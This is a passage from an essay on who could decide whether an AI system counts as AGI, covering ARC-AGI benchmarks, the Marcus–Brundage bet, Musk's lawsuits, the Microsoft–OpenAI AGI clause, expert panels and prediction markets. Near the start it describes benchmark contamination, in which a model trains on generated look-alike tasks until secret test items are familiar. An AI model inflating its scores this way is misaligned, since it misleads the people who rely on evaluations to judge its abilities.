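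ARC Prize has the kind of evidence that the critic in the example needed. The grids reach a model as numbers, each standing for a colour. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to "Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)" while working on a task. Those are the right colours, but the prompt had mentioned neither the colours nor ARC-AGI, so the model's training data must have included a lot of ARC material.

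*ARC-AGI-3* also explains how a developer could make a test less useful without seeing its secret questions. A model generates new tasks of the same type and solves them, a program checks the answers, and the model then trains on the reasoning that worked. After millions of rounds, few of the secret tasks will be unfamiliar. ARC Prize believes that something like this happened to versions 1 and 2, deliberately or not. The colour code is good evidence that the model had learned about the test, but it doesn't show how much this raised its score.

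The Decoder reports on a trial with Duke University that measured a similar effect. Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 97.1 per cent on a version 3 game for which people had built it a special harness, but zero on an unfamiliar game.

In December 2024 Chollet also wrote that AGI will be here when it becomes impossible to create tasks that are easy for ordinary people and hard for AI. By that criterion, each version of ARC-AGI is a new search for such tasks, and the standard has not changed. *ARC-AGI-3* calls the gap between current AI and AGI "definitionally a moving target", but this does not concede the charge, because the gap moves as AI improves and the human level stays fixed.

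Nobody can prove that such tasks have run out, since failing to think of one doesn't show that none exists. How quickly AI masters each version gives a rough indication. Version 1 lasted about five years before o3, version 2 about 16 months before GPT-5.6 passed 90 per cent, and version 3 less than six months before Astra. If a well-funded team spent a year looking for a version 4 and AI mastered every candidate within weeks, Chollet would have to concede or explain himself.

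ARC Prize had expected AI to keep needing more actions than people, even in games that AI could solve, but it has conceded that Astra proved this wrong. For its next benchmark, it is considering how to test recursive self-improvement and open-ended innovation. Ordinary people don't find either easy, so if ARC Prize denied that a system was AGI because it failed such a test, it would be abandoning Chollet's criterion, and the charge of moving the goalposts would be justified.

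Some of the suspicion comes from how outsiders describe the tests. Semafor reported in the spring that ARC-AGI-3 would warn when true AGI arrived. In September, ARC Prize wrote that it had made clear at the launch that a top score would not be proof of AGI. Readers who had seen only the first report could reasonably feel that the goalposts had moved.

### Moving the posts closer

Marcus, Quattrociocchi and Capraro make the opposite charge, that people who say AGI has arrived have weakened the term. They trace its original meaning to work such as a 2007 paper by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which defined intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Since then, they argue, some definitions have required only high benchmark scores and others only economic usefulness, often as the commercial incentives for looser definitions grew.

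The history doesn't fit that account neatly. Gubrud's original definition was already partly about work, and OpenAI's charter sets a stricter standard than matching people. Chen and colleagues can't have abandoned Legg and Hutter's definition unless they once held it. Many claimants with different fixed standards can look like one claimant who keeps lowering the standard, just as Ana, Ben and Chloe looked like one retreating critic.

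A claimant is at fault if he treated a stricter standard as necessary and dropped it only because no system met it. Huang's standard, an app that is briefly worth a billion dollars, is lenient, but leniency alone isn't this fault. Altman comes closer to it. *35 thoughts about AGI and 1 about GPT-5* reports that when OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, Altman told reporters we will have AGI when AIs get continuous learning. Its author had never heard Altman mention that gap before, and naming it made his standard stricter. About six months later, Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had basically built AGI. If he meant this literally, rather than spiritually as he later said, and had nothing new to report about continuous learning, he had dropped his own requirement.

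A standard can also become easier to meet without anybody claiming AGI. When ARC-AGI-3 launched, The Decoder reported that the human baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players. ARC Prize's September analysis of Astra used an easier baseline, the median among players who finished the level.

### Commitments made in advance

People can avoid most of these arguments by writing down the standard before they know the result, though an offer to bet commits only the person who makes it. Marcus has tried this several times. Wadhwa and Marcus (2022), in *Elon Musk, these experts will bet you $500,000 that you’re wrong*, challenged Musk over his forecast of AGI. Musk later predicted an AI smarter than any single human by about the end of 2025. In *$10 million says we won’t see human-superior AGI*, Marcus describes how an investor offered to raise Marcus's stake against that prediction to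 $10 million. Other sceptics have written very exact terms. One task in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* is to unload a dishwasher without breaking anything, in less than 120 per cent of the time people take on average.

Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, did agree to terms. Marcus and Brundage, in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?*, set out ten tasks on 30 December 2024:

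- Four are things they would expect of ordinary adults: follow a new film and answer questions about it, do the same with a new novel, write short biographies and obituaries without inventing anything, and learn the basics of almost any new video game within minutes or hours.
- Two take an expert: write persuasive legal briefs without made-up cases, and write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description in ordinary language.
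- Four would stretch the most capable people: write Pulitzer-calibre books, write Oscar-calibre screenplays and make Nobel-calibre scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement, and translate proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a program can check.

If AI can do at least eight of these by the end of 2027, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. Otherwise, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity that Marcus chooses. A panel of judges acceptable to both will decide, with broad discretion, and can take months if necessary. Ten separate systems wouldn't count, but some tailoring is allowed, using roughly $1 million in computing and ten person-weeks of work for each task. Both men agree that eight successes would be "strong evidence" of generality, but they don't call them sufficient for AGI.

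They have since made one task easier. It originally covered arbitrary proofs, but now calls for 20 papers from different areas of mathematics, and the system must get all 20 right. The papers may use only results that formal libraries already contain or that a reader can trace back to those libraries with a little extra reading. They said they made the change because the mathematician Daniel Litt had raised concerns about how the challenge was set up. This did change the standard, but they did it openly and for a reason unrelated to who was winning.

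Three of the ten tasks demand work worthy of a Pulitzer, an Oscar or a Nobel, and a system that did only the other seven would fall one short of the pass mark. A commenter under the bet objected that these three come close to requiring superintelligence. Marcus could therefore win against a system that many people would call AGI, so his win wouldn't show that AGI hadn't arrived. A win for Brundage would be more informative, because Marcus has said in advance what he would take it to mean.

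The bet's page still had no ruling in June 2026, and the deadline is more than a year away. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 per cent chance in January 2025, before nearly all the results that now matter. Astra's scores on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to the bet's video game task, but ARC-AGI-3 consists of turn-based puzzles on a small grid, while the task covers "almost any" new game. Piper's trouble getting good prose out of the models suggests that they are still some way from writing the books and screenplays the bet requires.

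The judges would have to decide whether the Riemann proof is the kind of discovery the bet was meant to cover, and whether a project that Alpöge steered for six weeks had "little or no human involvement". If they said yes to both, Brundage would need seven of the remaining nine tasks, and could win even if AI had not produced a good book or screenplay.

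## Who has been asked to decide, and what happened

The judges in Marcus and Brundage's bet may not have to rule until the end of 2027. Other bodies have already had a chance to decide whether a system is AGI, or have taken up the question themselves. They include two courts, a company board, a panel of experts, a benchmark organisation, a learned society and several prediction markets.

### The lawsuit over GPT-4

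Elon Musk co-founded OpenAI with Altman and Brockman in 2015, but later left and started a rival, xAI. On 29 February 2024 he sued the two men and OpenAI, accusing them of breaking a promise to develop AGI openly and without profit. In *Complaint*, Musk (2024) asked the Superior Court in San Francisco for a "judicial determination that GPT-4 constitutes Artificial General Intelligence". He also asked for a similar ruling on other OpenAI models still in development, including Q*, a secret project that Reuters had reported on.

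Musk asked for these rulings because OpenAI had licensed only its pre-AGI technology to Microsoft, so if GPT-4 was AGI, Microsoft had no right to it. The board of OpenAI's non-profit parent was supposed to decide when the company had reached AGI, but Musk argued that nobody could trust it to do so. Most of its members had left in November 2023, after they fired Altman and he returned within days. According to Musk, Altman picked the new members with Microsoft's blessing, and they knew too little about AI to judge. Because Microsoft would lose its rights to anything the board called AGI, Musk expected the board to keep putting off that decision.

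His worry about the board was reasonable, but Musk wasn't a neutral party either, since he owned a competitor.

Musk defined AGI as a machine "having intelligence for a wide variety of tasks like a human". This is close to the permissive standard that Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had used four months earlier. His evidence included GPT-4's scores on the bar exam (90th percentile), the verbal section of a graduate admissions test (99th percentile) and a sommelier exam (77 per cent). He also quoted "Sparks", in which Microsoft's own researchers wrote that one could reasonably view GPT-4 as an early version of AGI. But in the same sentence they called that version "still incomplete", a qualification that supports OpenAI's case at least as much as Musk's.

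He also claimed that GPT-4 was better than people at a wide variety of economically valuable tasks. That resembles the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter, but the definition requires a system to be highly autonomous and to outperform people at *most* such work. GPT-4 could, for example, write a good answer to a bar exam question without being able to run a law practice.

OpenAI replied six days later with its *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024), which denied that GPT-4 was AGI and that any founding agreement with Musk existed. OpenAI asked for a dedicated judge, partly because it expected disputes over expert evidence and over how much of its technology Musk could see. The question of access would come up in any serious attempt to rule on a company's unreleased models, because the experts would need to examine them. In this case, Musk was asking for access while running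 a competing business.

The public might not have learned much about AGI from a ruling. A court interpreting a licence normally looks at what the companies that signed it meant by its terms, so the court could have decided who was allowed to sell GPT-4 while leaving everyone else free to use "AGI" differently. Microsoft, which stood to lose its rights, wasn't a defendant. Musk withdrew the suit before the court decided any of this.

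### The trial of 2026

Musk sued again in federal court on 5 August 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He now argued mainly that OpenAI couldn't become a for-profit corporation without violating the purpose for which he had helped found it (Fortune, 2024). The court dismissed or narrowed several of his claims over the next two years, and he dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial.

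The two remaining claims were that OpenAI and its leaders had breached a charitable trust by failing to use donations for the charity's purpose, and that they had unjustly enriched themselves. A court can decide both without deciding whether any model is AGI.

AGI still came up throughout the trial, because OpenAI's mission is to ensure that it benefits humanity. But Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers reassured the jurors that "this isn't a technical case" in the way a patent dispute is, The Information reported. She called it a case about broken promises and stopped both sides from going into detail about the risks of AGI. Her approach seems right, because the jurors needed to know what Altman had promised and what he did afterwards, and choosing between Chollet's definition of AGI and the charter's would not have helped them.

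The trial ended on 18 May 2026 without settling even the question about the charity. AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the nine jurors took two hours to find that Musk had missed the legal deadline for suing. Such a deadline applies whether or not the accusation is true. The verdict was only advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed his claims. Musk planned to appeal, but even if he wins, the revived claims will still be about a charity's promises and its leaders' gains.

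The trial didn't produce an agreed meaning of AGI either. AP described AGI as "a better-than-human form of AI", whereas under Musk's first complaint a machine needed only a range of abilities like a person's.

### The expert panel in Microsoft's contract

Microsoft and OpenAI came closer than Musk to creating an arbiter, because they could agree in advance to accept its ruling. Willison (2026), in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*, traces their arrangement to 2019, when OpenAI announced it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies". He points out that a contract needs a more concrete definition of AGI than the one in OpenAI's charter.

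Willison quotes a report that, under the companies' 2023 agreement, OpenAI would reach AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum total profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

An accountant would find that standard easier to apply than the charter's, but it has little to do with general intelligence. A narrow program that chose advertisements very well might earn $100 billion, and a generally intelligent machine would earn nothing if its owner gave it away. Because the standard concerns the *ability* to generate profits, someone would also still have had to forecast what the systems could earn.

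Under an agreement with Microsoft announced on 28 October 2025, OpenAI no longer had the final say on whether it had achieved AGI. If OpenAI declared AGI, an independent expert panel would verify the declaration (Microsoft, 2025). Both companies had good reason to want an outsider, because OpenAI paid Microsoft a share of its revenue and the payments would stop once the panel verified AGI. If those payments came to, say, $5 billion a year, a ruling one year earlier would save OpenAI $5 billion and cost Microsoft the same amount.

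The panel could act only after OpenAI declared that it had reached AGI. It could reject the claim, but the announcement gave Microsoft and the public no way to bring a model before the panel if OpenAI kept quiet. The panel would have been no help to someone like Musk, who thought OpenAI already had AGI and was refusing to admit it.

The announcement also left out nearly everything an outsider would need to judge the panel, including who its members would be, who would choose them, what definition and tests they would use, and whether either company could appeal. OpenAI (2025) published the same terms on its own site. In a joint statement on 27 February 2026, which Willison quotes, the companies confirmed that the contractual definition of AGI and the process for deciding were unchanged, but they didn't say what the definition was. If it was still the one based on profits, the panel might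 have needed expertise in accounting more than in computer science.

Two months later the companies rewrote the deal. Microsoft (2026) announced the new terms on 27 April, the day Musk's trial began.

| Term | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft | Until the panel verified AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap, whatever OpenAI's technological progress |
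| Microsoft's licence to models and products | Through 2032, including models made after AGI | Through 2032, but no longer exclusive |
| Microsoft's exclusive right to host access to OpenAI's models for software developers | Until AGI | Ended: OpenAI can use any cloud provider |
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods | Until the panel verified AGI or through 2030, whichever came first | Not mentioned |

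The April announcement doesn't mention AGI or the panel. Because the payments no longer depended on technological progress, Willison inferred that the AGI clause was no longer in effect, and analysts at Directions on Microsoft (2026) drew the same conclusion. Brockman said in September that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract, which supports their conclusion.

There is no public sign that the companies ever appointed anyone to the panel. OpenAI hadn't declared AGI, so the panel would have had nothing to decide. The arrangement lasted about six months and ended four months before Astra came out. Microsoft and OpenAI probably had more money depending on a definition of AGI than anyone else. They could have bound themselves to the experts' answer, but they chose a fixed date and a cap, which are much easier to plan around than a verdict on a disputed concept.

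### ARC Prize and Astra's twelve scores

ARC Prize considered whether Astra was AGI because it runs a benchmark with "AGI" in its name, though nobody with a contract or a lawsuit had asked it to. Its own definition requires an AGI to learn anything a person can, just as efficiently. In September it called Astra's results a major milestone but wrote that it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

Its main reason was that the games in ARC-AGI-3 are too narrow and predictable to represent the real world. This follows from the definition, which covers *any* human skill. The benchmark tests only one family of puzzles, so even a perfect score would not show whether the system could learn, for example, to negotiate a lease.

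A poor score could still count against a system. ARC Prize believes that a future AGI should be able to solve ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness, which gives a model all the information it needs but leaves it to decide what to write down and keep. Astra scored 62.7 per cent with this harness. If ARC Prize is right, that score is a better argument against calling Astra AGI than the narrowness of the games, because it concerns something Astra failed to do.

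The definition also leaves open whether to measure efficiency by actions, money or energy, and none of these is obviously the right measure. Astra needed fewer actions than the typical person on nearly every level, but its 99.9 per cent run cost $18,817, enough to pay people for more than 1,000 successful attempts. To set its human baseline, ARC Prize had recruited about 500 members of the public and paid them $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they finished. They tried about nine games in a session, so an attempt cost about $12.78, or $17.78 if they finished the game. ARC Prize also estimated that the electricity to power a brain for a whole session would cost about 0.6 cents.

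ARC Prize published twelve scores for Astra on its semi-private set of games, one for each combination of six reasoning-effort levels and two harnesses. The scores range from 17.5 to 99.9 per cent. With the standard harness, Astra scored lower on the low reasoning setting (17.5 per cent) than with reasoning turned off (35.2 per cent). Anyone ruling on whether Astra was AGI would have to specify which combination the ruling covered, and whether it would still apply if OpenAI changed the memory system around the same model.

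ARC Prize is independent enough of OpenAI to report results that OpenAI might not like, and it published the lower score beside the higher one. But it has an interest in the question, because it exists to measure the remaining gap between AI and AGI and would need a new purpose if it declared the gap closed. I don't think this explains its caution about Astra, since it had already said in the spring that a top score wouldn't prove AGI.

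### The AGI Society's table

The AGI Society, which runs an AGI conference and journal, published its report on 10 September, a week after the Astra launch. The Society noted that neither Brockman nor Huang had specified a definition, a test or a threshold. It collected the tests that researchers had proposed and compared them with the public evidence about Astra, rather than choosing one for Brockman and Huang.

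The tests differ a great deal in what they demand. Alongside Turing's test and Wozniak's coffee test, the report lists several that are less well known:

- The Lovelace Test requires a machine to produce something that its designers can't account for by pointing to its design.
- The Piaget–MacGyver Room requires it to pass any test that examiners can build from the things in a room.
- The Robot Student Test requires it to take university courses and pass them as a student would.
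- The Nilsson Employment Test requires it to do the jobs that people do for pay.
- The Anytime Universal Intelligence Test puts it through a series of computer-generated environments, and can accommodate very slow or very fast agents.

The report also discusses benchmarks for Atari games, robots, automated scientific discovery and driverless cars, as well as Marcus and Brundage's ten tasks, which Marcus had cited in his reply to Huang.

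The Society's table lists each test, what it evaluates and Astra's results. For both Turing's test and the Lovelace Test, the result is "Prior GPT evidence", meaning evidence from OpenAI's earlier models. That is reasonable for Turing's test, since GPT-4.5 passed a version of it and a newer model could probably do the same, but nobody has shown that Astra can.

The Lovelace Test has a deeper problem, because people disagree about what it means to account for an output. Vannacci thinks engineers can already account for everything a language model writes by pointing to next-token prediction, so in his view no model could pass. Someone who expects an account to identify the internal steps that led to a particular poem might decide that almost any model passes. More evidence about Astra wouldn't settle which reading is correct.

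The Society acknowledged that nobody had directly evaluated Astra on some proposed dimensions of general intelligence. A well-funded laboratory could run many of the missing evaluations, but even a full set of results would need a rule for deciding whether Astra is an AGI. Some of the tests require a body, so passing all of them can't be necessary unless an AGI must have one. The Society stated that "there is no generally accepted empirical test for AGI" and added that the problem was older than the current models. It cited a survey of proposed tests from a 2020 conference.

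That finding is useful, but the report couldn't end the argument. Brockman had never claimed that Astra passed a generally accepted test, so he could agree with the whole report and still think that OpenAI had reached AGI.

### Forecasters and surveys

Forecasting sites need questions that somebody can eventually answer, so they have to choose a standard in advance. For Metaculus's question about the first "weakly general" AI, a single system must pass a version of the Turing test and score at least 90 per cent on a test of working out what pronouns refer to. It must also do well on the mathematics section of the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages, and explore every room of the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge after the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play.

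These criteria are much clearer than "the ability to figure things out", but they can still measure the wrong thing. One requires that the system's training data contain fewer than ten SAT exams. A model trained on much of the internet will probably fail that condition, however good it is at mathematics. If Metaculus applied the rule strictly, it might have to reject a system that could prove the Riemann Hypothesis, but if it relaxed the rule, forecasters who had relied on the original wording could fairly complain. A ruling that a system was *weakly* general would also not satisfy anyone who uses a stricter definition.

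The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies the predictions of experts and skilled forecasters, settles its question by whether a majority of its expert panel agrees that AGI exists. Counting the votes gives a definite answer even if the experts are wrong, but someone who disagreed would learn only that most of the panel held the opposite view. A similar survey of the public would make Brockman's remark about "most people's AGI threshold" testable.

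The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence surveyed researchers for a report in 2025. About three-quarters of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. They were judging whether a method would work, though people often cite the result against claims that AGI has already arrived. They also answered before Astra, and could have changed their minds by the following autumn.

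### Markets on an announcement

Prediction markets do have to rule, because traders buy contracts that pay out if an event happens. The price of a contract indicates how likely traders think the event is. The Information reported that traders on Kalshi and Polymarket, the two biggest prediction markets, put the chance of OpenAI announcing AGI during the following year at 11 to 15 per cent.

These prediction markets avoid having to define AGI by settling on what a company announces. Solflare's *When will OpenAI achieve AGI?*, for example, pays if OpenAI announces that it has attained AGI, and the source for the outcome is OpenAI. Traders who bet "yes" in such a market would have won if OpenAI had announced in 2024 that GPT-4 was AGI, but they would lose if it built AGI without announcing it.

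Solflare's *When will any company achieve AGI?* covers a market that requires a company to announce officially and explicitly that it has achieved, attained, reached or developed AGI. Descriptions such as "AGI-like" or "near-AGI" don't count. The September statements came close enough to an announcement to test these rules.

Brockman's remarks probably fail that test. "Welcome to the AGI era" isn't a claim that OpenAI has achieved anything. "For me personally, I do think we're there" is more explicit, but he presented it as his own opinion. Huang said that AGI had arrived, but he was praising another company's model, and the market is about whether a company has announced its own achievement.

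Polymarket's version is less exact. ClearMarket's *Will OpenAI announce it has achieved AGI before 2027?*, a third-party guide to the market's rules, warns that the outcome depends on multiple sources, with no way to break a tie between them. If half the newspapers reported that OpenAI had announced AGI and the other half reported that Brockman had given a personal opinion, the rules wouldn't determine which account to accept. Disputes go to a system called UMA, in which holders of a digital token vote on the answer. In this case, they would vote on how to interpret a press briefing, and they wouldn't need to know anything about AI to do so.

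In early June the guide showed the market at 12 per cent, about four months after Altman told Forbes that OpenAI had "basically" built AGI. Traders evidently didn't expect that remark to count. Benzinga's *Jensen Huang Saya AGI Has Arrived* (2026), published four days after the Astra launch, promised to tell readers what bettors thought OpenAI would announce before 2027, which suggests that Brockman's remarks hadn't ended the market either. The market runs until 31 December 2026.

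### The bodies compared

| Body | What it could decide | Standard for AGI | Independence | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco court, 2024 | Whether GPT-4 was AGI and so outside Microsoft's licence | Musk proposed human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks | Independent of both sides | Musk withdrew the suit |
| Federal court, 2026 | Whether OpenAI and its leaders had broken a charitable trust or enriched themselves | None needed | Independent of both sides | Dismissed because Musk sued too late |
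| OpenAI's board, until October 2025 | When Microsoft's rights ended | In a private contract; reportedly the ability to earn about $100 billion | None | Never declared AGI |
| Expert panel, from October 2025 | Whether a declaration by OpenAI was correct | In a private contract | Promised, but the companies named no members | No public sign that it met |
| ARC Prize | Nothing binding | Acquiring any human skill as efficiently as people do | Separate from OpenAI | Did not call Astra AGI |
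| AGI Society | Nothing binding | Many proposed tests | Separate from OpenAI | Found no generally accepted test |
| Prediction markets | Who wins the bets | A company's announcement | Depends on what the company announces | Apparently still open after the September statements |

The courts, the board and the panel could have changed who owned what, but none of them ruled on whether a system was AGI. ARC Prize and the AGI Society examined Astra, but nobody had agreed to be bound by their findings. The markets can make people pay, but only because the bets are about an announcement rather than a machine.

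The table also shows a difference in openness. ARC Prize published its definition, scores and reasons, so critics can identify exactly where it went wrong. The contract panel's decision might have moved billions of dollars, but if the panel had verified AGI under an unpublished definition, outsiders couldn't have told whether it had found general intelligence or a very profitable product.

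## What an adjudicating body would need to be accepted

A body can be correct about whether a system is AGI, have the authority to decide, and have its decision followed, but none of these guarantees the others. ARC Prize may well be right not to call Astra AGI, but nobody has to act on its opinion. The court in San Francisco had the authority to interpret Microsoft's licence, but it might have been wrong about GPT-4. Traders on Polymarket are bound by the token holders' vote because it determines the payouts, but owning a token doesn't entitle anyone to define AGI.

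### The right to rule

Buchanan and Keohane (2006), in *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, discuss bodies such as the World Trade Organization, which make rules for countries but are not governments, and distinguish two senses of legitimacy. A body is legitimate in the normative sense if it has the right to rule, and in the sociological sense if people widely believe that it does. A survey could measure an AGI panel's sociological legitimacy but could not establish its normative legitimacy.

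On this account, accepting an authority means having a content-independent reason to comply, one that doesn't depend on liking the particular rule. A woman who has agreed to follow her club's rules has such a reason even when she thinks one of them is silly. If OpenAI would accept a panel's rulings only when it agreed with them, it wouldn't be treating the panel as an authority. So it's hard to tell whether the parties have accepted a panel until it rules against one of them.

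Buchanan and Keohane set a lower standard for legitimacy than for justice because people disagree about what justice requires. If people supported only institutions that met their own highest standards, they would rarely support the same one. Similarly, Chollet and Chen could both accept an AGI panel if they thought its rulings were worth having, even if they didn't both think it used the best definition.

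To be accepted, an institution must not persist in serious injustice, and it must roughly follow its stated procedures and goals. It must also provide benefits that people couldn't get from a clearly better arrangement. An AGI panel is unlikely to violate anyone's human rights, but it might well provide no such benefit, since companies can often get what they need from a contract with a fixed date.

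Outsiders often can't see whether an institution meets these conditions. Buchanan and Keohane therefore expect it to justify its more important decisions in public, to give critics the information they need to challenge them, and to be open to changing its goals. They compare an institution that withholds information to a used-car seller who won't let a mechanic examine the car, so that the buyer can reasonably suspect something is wrong with it. A panel could have the same suspicion about a model if the developer wanted it certified but wouldn't let the panel's experts look inside.

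Who a body answers to also matters. The World Bank has traditionally been highly accountable, but to its biggest donor countries. OpenAI and Microsoft could likewise have held their expert panel strictly to account while leaving everyone else no way to question it.

Consent doesn't fully justify an adjudicating body's authority. A small country has little choice but to join the WTO, so its consent isn't very voluntary. Two large companies can freely agree to obey a panel, but if its rulings also affected bookkeepers' jobs, the panel would owe a justification to the bookkeepers too, since they never agreed to obey it.

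### Why people ignore good advice

Cash, Clark and colleagues (2002), in *Salience, Credibility, Legitimacy and Boundaries*, studied a more practical problem, which is why decision-makers so often fail to use scientific information. They looked at water management in the United States, international agricultural research, El Niño forecasting and North Atlantic fisheries. In their view, information has to have three attributes before it influences decisions:

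- Salience means that the information bears on a choice somebody has to make, and arrives in time.
- Credibility means that the people using it think it meets scientific and technical standards.
- Legitimacy means that they think the process behind it was unbiased and took account of their concerns.

"Legitimacy" here depends on how people see the process, so it is closer to Buchanan and Keohane's sociological sense than to their normative one.

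Strength in one attribute doesn't make up for weakness in another. The Global Biodiversity Assessment addressed questions that didn't much interest the countries in the biodiversity convention, and those countries largely ignored it. In the early years of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, participants from developing countries objected that it included too few of their scientists. The AGI Society's report on Astra had a weakness like that of the biodiversity assessment. Its finding that no accepted test exists is credible but of little use to a company with a contract to apply.

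The attributes can also conflict. If OpenAI's engineers helped a panel choose its tests, the tests would be more likely to suit the way people use Astra, but critics would be more likely to suspect that OpenAI had rigged them. *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, an article that the same group published in 2003, recommends strengthening all three at once, which may not always be possible. *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies a version of the framework to expert panels, with quality, relevance and legitimacy as the criteria. Unlike fisheries scientists and fishing crews, who agree on what a fish is, an AGI panel would start without an agreed definition of its subject.

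### What a ruling can make true

Searle, who devised the Chinese room, also studied how people change things by speaking. When a manager tells an employee "You're fired", the employee loses the job because the manager has said so. Searle calls this kind of utterance a declaration. It works only within an institution, such as a company or a court, and only if the speaker has the right position there.

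No institution gives OpenAI's president the power to begin an era by declaring "Welcome to the AGI era". Searle holds that declarations generally need an institution behind them, but he makes an exception for declarations about language. Anyone can say "By AGI I mean a system that does most paid work better than people", and that settles what the speaker means. This helps to explain why there are so many definitions of AGI but no rulings on whether it has arrived.

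Judges and umpires make declarations that are also claims of fact. An umpire who calls a runner out is claiming that a fielder tagged him in time, which may be false. But if the call survives any appeal, the runner is out for the purposes of the game. Searle points out that institutions need people who can make such declarations, because an argument about the facts has to end before anyone can take the next step.

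A panel could give a machine the status of "AGI for the purposes of this contract", but not the ability to do a bookkeeper's job. In a later article, *Human Social Reality and Language*, Searle draws a similar distinction between a pocket knife, which works because of its physical structure, and a 20-euro note, which works only because people accept it as money. Like the banknote, the contractual status depends on acceptance. A system has that status if the body that the parties recognise says so, even if that body is wrong about what the system can do.

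People can create this kind of authority informally. Searle imagines a group whose members won't decide anything until Sally arrives, which in effect makes her the boss. An organisation could become the arbiter of AGI claims in the same way if developers and their critics got used to waiting for its verdict. ARC Prize is one candidate, since both sides already cite its scores.

Acceptance can't be all that matters, though. *Restructuring Searle’s Making the Social World* objects that people have human rights even when nobody recognises them. Flynn, in *A Realer Institutional Reality*, also considers the objection that an account based on collective acceptance can't make sense of dissenters. She answers that institutions often rest on shared beliefs about why they are justified, as well as on acceptance. An AGI panel would have dissenters from its first day, so it would have to offer a justification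 they could accept even when they disliked the ruling.

### What the past disputes suggest

Each requirement below addresses something that went wrong, or could easily have gone wrong, in an earlier dispute over whether a system was AGI.

| Requirement | Failure it addresses |
|---|---|
| A standard fixed before the results | Brockman and Huang stated no test for Astra, so the AGI Society had to collect tests afterwards |
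| Judges with no stake in the answer | OpenAI's board was to decide when Microsoft's rights ended |
| Seats for rival views | Feser and Maudlin could reject Chen and colleagues' conclusion because they rejected the method |
| Competence, with access to the system | Outside experts couldn't check "Sparks" on the version of GPT-4 that Microsoft had tested |
| Published reasons and dissents | The contract panel would have applied a definition that outsiders had never seen |
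| A way to revise the standard | Metaculus has a limit on exam papers in training data that suits few modern models |
| A stated purpose | Under the reported profit test, "AGI" could have meant a very profitable product |
| Parties who agree in advance to comply | OpenAI and its critics were free to ignore ARC Prize and the AGI Society |

Parties to a contract can generally release each other from an agreement to comply with a panel's rulings, as Microsoft and OpenAI soon did. A panel would be harder to abolish if a law established it or if more parties had to agree to end it. Someone other than the developer should also be able to bring a case, since the panel in the Microsoft and OpenAI contract could do nothing until OpenAI declared AGI.

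It's hard to find judges who are competent but have no stake. Many of the people who know most about frontier models work for the companies that build them, own shares in those companies or compete with them. These people could give evidence without voting. Experts may also have reputations to protect. A scholar who has spent 20 years arguing that machines can't think, or predicting that they will, would find it awkward to rule the other way. A panel can't exclude everyone in this position without losing most of the experts, but it can publish nominees' earlier statements and let each side reject a few nominees.

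If the body includes judges with rival views, whoever appoints them may settle the case before anyone tests a system. For example, if four of nine judges believe that no computer program could be intelligent, a system must convince all five others to win a majority. One solution is to have two bodies. People with rival views, including those who think the term "AGI" is useless, would help write the standard and decide what a ruling may claim. A smaller group of examiners would then test whether a system meets the standard. Someone who thinks behaviour can't establish intelligence could, for instance, insist that the ruling refer only to performance.

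An adjudicating body can revise its standard and still judge each system by fixed terms if changes apply only to later cases. Marcus and Brundage amended a task in the middle of their bet, which was slightly riskier. A panel with more at stake should finish judging a system under the old wording, even if that wording has proved flawed, and then correct it for the next system.

Publishing everything would also do some harm. Developers could train on a panel's test questions if they were released early, so the panel would have to keep them secret until after the ruling. Judges who deliberated on camera might play to their supporters. Buchanan and Keohane cite the finding that negotiators take more aggressive positions when the public can watch. They still think institutions should be open unless there is a good reason not to be. An AGI panel could reasonably keep its discussions private while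 publishing its scores, reasons and dissents.

Marcus and Brundage's small bet meets more of these requirements than the contract panel did, because they published the tasks and the pass mark in advance and have to agree on the judges. They haven't promised that the judges will publish their reasons, but that omission is easier to accept when the loser only has to give money to charity.

### Three judges and two conditions

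Even competent and honest judges can produce a ruling that contradicts itself. Suppose a panel's standard counts a system as AGI if it is both broad and reliable, and not otherwise. Three judges vote as follows:

| | Is it broad? | Is it reliable? | Is it AGI? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Judge B | Yes | No | No |
| Judge C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge is consistent, but the panel finds, by two votes to one on each question, that the system is broad, that it is reliable, and that it isn't AGI. Yet under the panel's own standard, any broad and reliable system is AGI. List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, call this pattern the discursive dilemma. Legal scholars had already noticed it in courts with several judges. In one of their cases, the court has to decide whether a valid contract existed and whether the defendant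 broke it, and the defendant is liable only if both are true.

If the panel votes on each condition and lets the verdict follow, it will find that the system is AGI. If the same judges, with the same opinions, vote only on the verdict, they will find that it isn't. Courts don't offer a ready-made solution. Grossi and Pigozzi (2012) quote the scholars Kornhauser and Sager as admitting that they had "no clear understanding of how a court should proceed" in such cases.

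Adding conditions can make the conflict worse. Suppose the standard also requires continual learning, and each judge thinks the system fails a different one of the three conditions. Each condition then gets two votes out of three, so a panel that votes condition by condition has to rule that the system is AGI, although all three judges think it isn't. List and Pettit give an example with the same pattern, in which employees decide whether to give up a pay rise to buy safety equipment.

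With two conditions, the problem isn't especially rare. If three judges each decided whether each condition was met by tossing a coin, six of the 64 equally likely sets of votes, or about 9 per cent, would produce the contradiction.

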